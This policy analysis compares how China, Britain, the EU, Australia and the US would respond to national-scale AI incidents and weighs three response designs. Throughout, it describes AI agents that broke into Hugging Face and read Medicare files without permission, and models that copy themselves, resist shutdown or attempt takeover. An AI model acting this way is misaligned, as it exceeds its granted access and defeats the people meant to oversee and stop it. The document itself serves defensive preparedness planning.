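China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reads this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

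The more detailed text is a set of guidelines for generative AI services, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The committee took ten categories of incident from an existing Chinese standard and defined four levels of severity. The response has the same four phases as China's general emergency law:

1. Prevention and preparedness, which includes investing in emergency measures before anything goes wrong.
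2. Monitoring and early warning, for which the guidelines recommend automatic, real-time checks of what goes into a model and what comes out.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, after which the company assesses how well it responded.

China's phases have the advantage of connecting AI to a system that officials have used for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. A provincial official who has never dealt with an AI incident would at least recognise the procedure. China also has some legal power before an incident, since providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release since 2023.

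But the guidelines are non-binding and address companies that provide AI services. The incidents they cover include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampered models and hidden backdoors, all of which involve an attacker. A separate framework, also non-binding, adds "prevent loss of control" as a principle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. It is unclear whether anyone has practised using the AI guidelines across several sectors.

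China lists AI in its national plan and has written guidelines for companies, which is more than most countries have done. But the listing doesn't specify who would make which decisions in a crisis involving a hospital, a bank and an AI developer. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that China alone has a national plan for an AI crisis.

### Britain

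Britain plans for emergencies by ranking risks according to their likelihood and impact, a method that suits AI poorly. The National Security Risk Assessment, the secret analysis behind the public risk register, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

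The likelihood limit, about 1 in 50,000 over the two years, is so low that it would exclude few of the incidents that worry people, and some forecasts put severe AI risks well above it. The larger difficulty is that officials need a credible estimate for an event that has never happened and whose likelihood experts disagree on by orders of magnitude. The two-year limit adds to this, because an agent capable of causing a national disruption might always seem to be three years away, and so fall outside the limit, until one exists.

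The register also classes AI as a chronic risk (a long-term pressure such as an ageing population) rather than an acute one (a sudden event that needs an emergency response). It includes a scenario for a cyberattack on telecommunications but none for an AI agent that disables the same network. If that happened, presumably COBR would still meet and the government would use the cyberattack plan.

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting supplies of money, food, water or energy, and existing law isn't enough. The threat doesn't have to come from an attacker. The Act would be much less useful against a developer whose staff and servers are all abroad.

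Britain also has a tool that doesn't depend on forecasts, the National Capabilities Assessment, in which the Cabinet Office examines what the government can do in an emergency. The 2026 edition covered all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, a separate team looked for weaknesses in the findings. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But no public body has the job of working out which capabilities an AI crisis would need.

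The researchers planned to rate 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power, against 28 scenarios, but had time to rate only 13 of the capabilities. Existing institutions could handle part of the cyber scenarios but much less of the loss-of-control ones. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking one could make the whole response fail.

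These ratings are weak evidence because the team produced them itself and rated each capability no more than twice. It treats the results as tentative. Their direction is still plausible, since governments have spent twenty years building institutions for cyberattacks and have built almost none for runaway agents. The team's easiest recommendation to carry out, naming a lead institution in advance for each kind of AI crisis, doesn't depend on the ratings.

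### The European Union

The European Union has the strongest legal power over AI developers of the five. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply even when there is no attacker, because they depend on whether the model is dangerous.

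These regulatory powers are slow to use, though. The AI Office will normally talk to a developer and evaluate the model before it demands a withdrawal, which could easily take longer than the incident.

The voluntary Code of Practice gives the authorities some time to plan. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers that sign it sort dangerous capabilities into tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. The Code also establishes that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies to stay silent.

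Cyber crises fall under a separate law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022. Each member state must write a national plan for large-scale incidents and name an authority to manage them. An incident is large-scale if it overwhelms one member state or has a significant impact on at least two. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks. A network of the national authorities, EU-CyCLONe, shares information and coordinates the response, but governments keep the power to act. The EU's cybersecurity agency tests the arrangements in a large exercise, Cyber Europe, usually every two years.

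In an AI incident, the EU would need both EU-CyCLONe, whose members would know which hospitals had failed, and the AI Office, which could put pressure on the developer. It is unclear whether the two have ever practised together.

### Australia

Australia decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The framework assigns a minister, a coordinating department and a plan to each kind of hazard, but AI isn't on the list. The closest entry is cyber incidents, for which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

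Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum that this is a poor fit. Officials define a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If a model coached somebody through making a biological weapon, none of these would suffer, and the cybersecurity minister would be an odd person to lead. They propose a dedicated AI crisis plan that would:

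- add AI incidents to the framework as a hazard of their own
- bring AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts into the government's crisis meetings, and introduce them to officials beforehand
- settle who can authorise measures such as restricting a model or returning to an earlier version, and what those measures would break
- include incidents that start abroad
- practise scenarios in which an AI failure spreads through several sectors

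One proposal would extend Australia's critical infrastructure law, which gives the government some emergency powers over operators but doesn't treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

Grundy and Sadler wrote before the Medicare breach became public, and the breach supports only part of their case. It clearly fits the cyber definition, because an agent read files it had no right to read. Their other example, a model that copies itself and resists shutdown, would probably fit too once it reached somebody else's computers. The problem in the Medicare case was that nobody had arranged how OpenAI should reach the right officials. Either a crisis plan with a list of contacts or a better cyber plan would have helped.

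Since the disclosure, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised an investigation, and HeadTopics reported that the government will introduce mandatory AI safety standards with criminal penalties. The standards may make developers more careful and quicker to report, but they are not a crisis plan. The government does not appear to have adopted the one Grundy and Sadler proposed.

### Legal power, written procedure and practice

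Gaps in national plans are common. A government can have a detailed procedure that nobody has tried, or a strong legal power but no procedure for using it quickly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also clear weak points. Governments may have secret plans that such a comparison misses, but AI developers and hospitals would find it hard to follow a plan they had never seen.

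Written procedures can also be unsuited to AI incidents. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that standard guides such as NIST's do not adequately address AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe. Operators who can't tell how far a problem extends may then shut down far more than they need to.

In the table below, "practice" includes real emergencies as well as exercises.

| Government | Legal power over AI companies | Written procedure | Practice | Does it cover an AI system acting without an attacker? |
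|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Little specific to AI at federal level; early access and the ten practices are voluntary | PPD-41, a national plan from 2016 and the ten practices | Regular cyber exercises; a four-hour AI exercise in 2024 | Yes under PPD-41 and the ten practices; apparently not in CISA's playbook |
| China | Registration and security assessment before release for many public services | AI security named in the national plan; guidelines for AI companies | Long experience with other emergencies; unclear for AI | Partly, mostly through a non-binding framework |
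| Britain | Broad emergency regulations, weaker against companies abroad | General crisis arrangements; no acute AI scenario in the risk register | Assessment of 23 general capabilities in 2026; unclear for AI | Not by name, but emergency law does not require an attacker |
| European Union | Strong: the AI Office can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Reporting code for AI; separate plans for cyber crises | Regular cyber exercises; unclear for AI | Yes, in both the AI and the cyber rules |
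| Australia | Some emergency powers over infrastructure, with AI computing poorly covered; mandatory standards promised | General crisis framework and a cyber plan; an AI plan only proposed | National exercise programme; the slow response to the Medicare breach | Only if the event also counts as a cyber incident or another listed hazard |

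## Whether an AI incident needs its own response structure

Most of the plans that would apply to a national-scale AI incident began as plans for cyberattacks. The case for building something separate rests on four premises:

1. Some AI incidents have no attacker.
2. Cyber plans assign work as if there were one.
3. AI companies hold the decisive evidence and controls.
4. Events may move too fast for officials to improvise.

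If all four are true, a government has good reason to prepare for AI incidents, but it could do so by adding what is missing to its existing plans. The case for a separate structure therefore also depends on whether officials can adapt those plans well enough.

### Some incidents have no attacker

There is good evidence for this premise. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and American agencies now have an official definition for such events.

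The best objection to a separate response structure is that the cause of an incident matters little to the people who need help. A hospital without power needs fuel for its generator, transport for its most fragile patients and staff who can work on paper, whether a hacker, an AI agent or a fallen tree cut the power. Emergency managers already organise this help, and a second organisation for AI incidents would compete with them for the same fuel, vehicles and staff.

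Relief would be most of the work in a bad AI incident, and it is much the same whatever the cause. The decisions that end an incident, such as when AI agents may restart, do depend on the cause, but a few specialists could advise on them. This supports having a small team of AI specialists rather than a parallel emergency service.

### Cyber plans assign work as if there were an attacker

This premise is only partly true. The American plan puts the FBI in charge of investigating, but it also covers accidents. Its clearer gap is that it gives nobody the job of dealing with an AI developer.

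Officials could probably close that gap with a few pages of new instructions. NIST, the NSA and CISA took a similar approach in their ten practices for incidents with AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that they drew on NIST's existing handbook for cyber incidents and its experience testing advanced models. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's warning that the usual response cycle "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, but NIST plans to extend the handbook rather than replace it.

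That is good evidence that a single organisation can adapt its procedures, but weaker evidence about national plans, where a change may move responsibility from one agency to another.

### AI companies hold the evidence and the controls

A developer that hosts a model has the logs and can suspend the model, but victims also have evidence of their own. Mitiga's co-founder points out in TechRadar that a company keeps its own records of logins, cloud accounts and code repositories. He advises companies to store these records where an agent cannot reach them and to verify the agent's account of its actions. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

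A victim's records may not show why an AI agent acted as it did. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop said that ordinary security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour.

Private companies also hold decisive evidence and controls in incidents unrelated to AI. In 2024, for example, CrowdStrike had to correct its own faulty file. Governments have dealt with such companies without a separate emergency structure for each technology. No company can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, so a structure built around a few developers would be least useful in incidents involving those models. The fact that AI developers hold decisive evidence and controls mainly supports legal duties for them, contracts that require vendors to report incidents, and tested telephone numbers.

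### Events may move too fast to improvise

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. A dedicated AI committee would also be too slow for an incident that is over in minutes, when only automatic limits and fallbacks already in place would help. A better response structure could make more difference in incidents that last hours, days or weeks, as the known incidents with AI agents have.

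Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 rather than beforehand. Governments were able to improvise in those cases, but doing so used up time at the start.

Detailed preparation can also fail. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A detailed plan for a runaway agent might be just as unsuitable if the actual incident was a faulty update.

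### Adding an AI annex to the cyber plan

An annex would keep the existing lead agencies and set out what they should do differently when an AI system may be involved. It could name the official who calls the developer, the specialists who judge whether a model is at fault, and the person who must agree before agents restart. It would need few new powers, and the most useful would probably be a legal duty for developers and cloud companies to preserve their logs and answer urgent questions at any hour.

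NIST's work could supply much of the technical content. One idea from its workshop is to contain an agent by revoking its permissions on every connected service, as well as isolating one computer. NIST also plans to work on what AI systems should log and to form a community of specialists who would exchange lessons and might hold practice exercises.

The main advantage of an annex is that the response can begin before anyone knows the cause. If payment and hospital systems fail together, the cyber agencies can start work and call in AI specialists as soon as someone suspects that an AI model caused the failures.

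An AI annex to a cyberattack response plan could fail because officials who are used to looking for intruders keep looking for one. They might also never activate the plan if a medical model gives dangerous advice while every computer works normally. An annex is also easy to forget once written, particularly if the lead agency considers accidents a low priority.

### An American proposal for an AI emergency office

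A separate AI emergency plan would have its own lead, triggers and powers. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early case for one in the United States. They worked through three imagined emergencies:

- An AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold. The company keeps using it because it fears its competitors, and people lose control of the system.
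- A foreign state steals the weights of a similar system.
- A company publishes a model's weights, and users get around its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

For each emergency, they asked whether the government could detect the threat, get the warning to senior officials and respond in time. They described a government employee who receives a worrying report but doesn't know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who doesn't understand why it matters. Two years later, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach stalled at roughly this stage in Australia.

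Wasil and colleagues' main remedy is an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the office the United States created after COVID-19 to prepare for pandemics. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president. The plans would include agreed triggers and contact details for AI companies and cloud providers, and agencies would practise them regularly. Wasil and colleagues also want officials to interview researchers at the leading developers, perhaps monthly, and to station inspectors inside those companies. In the first 48 hours of a loss of control, the government would halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts.

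Parts of the proposal are out of date. It builds on reporting duties in an executive order by President Biden, but federal arrangements for advanced AI are now mostly voluntary. The office would also do more to prevent an emergency than to help people through one. For stolen or published weights, Wasil and colleagues concentrate on prevention because nobody can take the weights back. They say little about how a hospital would keep working during an emergency.

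### A legal duty to report within 24 hours

A fuller set of legal powers comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. It would work like this:

1. Before releasing an advanced model to the public, the provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a non-expert attack a power grid.
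2. Any event that weakens a claim in that case counts as an incident, even if it does no harm.
3. The provider notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
5. Afterwards, the agency can demand logs, documents and access to the model. It can then order all relevant providers to improve their safety procedures.

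Ortega gives a hypothetical example in which a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The provider had claimed that its safeguards would prevent this, so the event counts as an incident. The provider telephones the agency six hours after the discovery, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days later, investigators begin examining the logs and find a new way around the model's safeguards. The agency then requires other providers to test their models against it.

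Each step has a precedent in three American industries where an accident or attack can kill many people.

| Industry | Deadline for notice | What the government can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates and changes safety rules |
| Aviation | Immediately | The National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and the Federal Aviation Administration makes rules |
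| Life sciences | 24 hours after an organism escapes containment | Inspectors can enter laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms without warning |

These industries also report near-misses. In 2024 a nuclear company notified the regulator that a backup barrier against radiation had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the regulator placed at least two of its own staff at every nuclear plant.

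The proposal's definition of an incident is useful because providers decide much of what counts as one in advance. Under the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, staff have to judge whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, which is hard to do at short notice. However, a provider could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

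The analogy with other industries is weaker than the table suggests. Ortega bases it on the similar scale of possible harm, but an incident regime also depends on whether the regulator can find the source and stop it. A reactor stays in one place under one operator, and the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within an hour of the first crash on 11 September 2001. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, may be running in several countries on computers that no agency has listed.

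The proposal would also miss some of the incidents most relevant here. It covers publicly released models, so it would leave out most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though Ortega says national security cases could in principle include models used only inside a company. A faulty update that stopped card payments might not be covered either, unless the provider had made a claim about reliability. The proposal leaves open how to treat open-weight models and whether an agency would have enough technical skill to investigate.

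### Gruetzemacher's classes of response

Gruetzemacher focuses on the most extreme emergencies, where regaining control of an AI system is either extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useful only while regaining control is possible. For the impossible cases, he wants governments to put safeguards in place beforehand. For example, robots could stop working unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission, and power plants could keep a physical off switch that nobody can override through a network.

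For the costly cases, he grades the response in three classes. He treats accidents differently from cases where an AI system resists control.

| Class | If the AI system resists control | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | More monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, closed environments, human approval |
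| 1: serious restrictions | Divide or shut down networks, cut off computing, coordinate with other countries | Order shutdowns across sectors, divide national networks, control access to computing |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and industrial production | Shut down systems in several countries and cut links between them |

Gruetzemacher also wants countries to become better able to withstand their own countermeasures. Leaders would be more willing to shut down networks if people could still get food, medicine and electricity. He argues that this might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. That claim is much more speculative because it assumes the system would weigh its chances as a human enemy might.

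This framework suits extreme cases better than typical national-scale incidents. For example, a faulty update that stopped hospitals and banks from working would not be a loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense if the developer could fix it within hours. He also leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, says little about international coordination, and admits that the boundaries between the classes are unclear.

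### Planning around capabilities

The third design starts from what a government must be able to do in an emergency, such as reach a developer, cut off computing or restore a service. It doesn't require anyone to predict which emergency will happen. Mengesha and colleagues' August 2026 pilot study shows how this might work for AI.

They chose four kinds of threat and varied three conditions within each.

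| Threat | Conditions that vary |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread; whether the harm is tangible; whether the AI has repeatedly improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether they are authorised to use the AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
| AI and biology | Intent; authorisation; concentration of access |
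| AI and cyberattacks | Intent; concentration of access; action without human approval |

Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations for each of the four threats, or 32 in all, and the pilot used 28 scenarios. They were meant to cover varied situations, not just those planners already had in mind. An older set of American planning scenarios shows the danger of too narrow a range, because 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from it.

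Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness as negligible, partial or major, and its harmful side effects as low, significant or severe.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings:

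- **No regret:** the capability is needed, at least partly effective, and without severe side effects.
- **Decisive only:** it has a major effect, without severe side effects.
- **Do no harm:** it is at least partly effective, and its only costs are money and effort.
- **Load-bearing:** it is at least partly effective and has no substitute.
- **Worst case:** it meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence.

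Suppose a model has copied itself to rented computers. Cutting off those computers would have a major effect and nothing else would work, but other customers would lose service. The ability to cut off the computers passes the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules, but this significant side effect makes it fail the do-no-harm rule. Officials probably could not improvise the cutoff without a prior arrangement with the cloud companies.

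The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, or 364 of 1,820 possible combinations, and calls the results provisional.

In those ratings, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures, which mobilising institutions met in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model where people had deployed it. Coordination seems to help in almost all scenarios but seldom ends a crisis by itself.

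The pilot also compared what each kind of scenario required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 capabilities. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time. That calculation may be too pessimistic, because a partly successful response could still save many lives.

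This design could fail by producing a long list of capabilities that no agency owns or pays for. The method also doesn't cover when to use each capability or how to divide a budget among them. It assumes a generally competent government, so each country would still have to check what its own government can do.

### Choosing between the three designs

| Design | Who would lead | Powers needed | Best use | Likely failure |
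|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI annex to the cyber plan | The existing cyber agencies | Duties to preserve logs and answer urgent questions | Incidents whose cause is still unknown | Officials look only for an intruder, or never start the plan |
| Separate AI emergency plan | A new AI office or regulator | Rapid notice, access to models, orders to contain them | An AI system that is still acting outside human control | Agencies argue over whether AI is the cause and who is in charge |
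| General preparedness by capability | The national emergency authority, with a named agency for each task | General emergency powers, plus prior arrangements for computing and networks | Keeping people safe whatever the cause | Nobody develops the specialised AI capabilities |

An annex to an existing response plan seems the best place to start. A separate plan cannot begin until somebody decides that AI is responsible, which may take days, and its lead could be a new office that has never worked with a power company. Capability planning could then show what the annex lacks, and early results suggest that it mostly lacks the means to contain an AI system.

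Loss of control is the strongest reason for a separate plan, because existing institutions appear least able to handle it. Somani and colleagues found that governments and other organisations have no common framework for analysing or responding to it. A small permanent AI team could develop the necessary expertise and join the ordinary response whenever someone suspected that an AI system was involved. The team might take the lead if investigators confirmed that the system was still active and resisting control. But changing leaders during a crisis can cause confusion, so the government would have to agree on the conditions for a handover in advance and practise it.

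An exercise could test whether an annex to an existing plan works as well as a separate plan for AI incidents. Two groups of officials, one using each, could face the same simulated failure of payments and hospitals. Observers could record how long each group took to reach the right developer, stop the cause and get help to patients.

### Emergency powers over computing and communications

All three designs might eventually need powers to switch off computers or networks against their owners' wishes. Using these powers could do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher expects that even a few days without digital networks could severely disrupt supply chains, and that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people through shortages of medical care, food and water. Many of these people might have been in little danger from the AI system.

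A government could also abuse these powers. Shutting down a network to contain an agent would silence the journalists and political opponents who use it. Concentration of power is one of the four threats in the capability pilot, so a badly designed emergency power could help cause the kind of crisis planners want to prevent.

Gruetzemacher proposes that more severe measures should need approval from more senior officials. A Class 2 shutdown would need extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political authority. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for such a shutdown because a false alarm would be so destructive. But he concedes that strong enough evidence may be unlikely to arrive quickly, and suggests that a shutdown might have to go ahead by default if officials cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure. That seems dangerous, because an ordinary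 communications failure could also prevent officials from reaching them.

Powers over computing are easier to limit than powers over communications because an order can name particular machines and leave the rest running. Orders to restrict networks should probably meet a higher standard, with exceptions for emergency calls, hospitals and public warnings. The do-no-harm rule from the pilot could help lawmakers identify useful measures that don't harm other people, so that officials try those first.

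Time limits are harder to get right, because an automatic expiry date might release a resisting AI system before anyone has verified that the threat is gone. A law could instead require a court or legislature to renew the order every few days. The order could then last as long as necessary, but the officials who issued it would have to show their evidence to the court or legislature.
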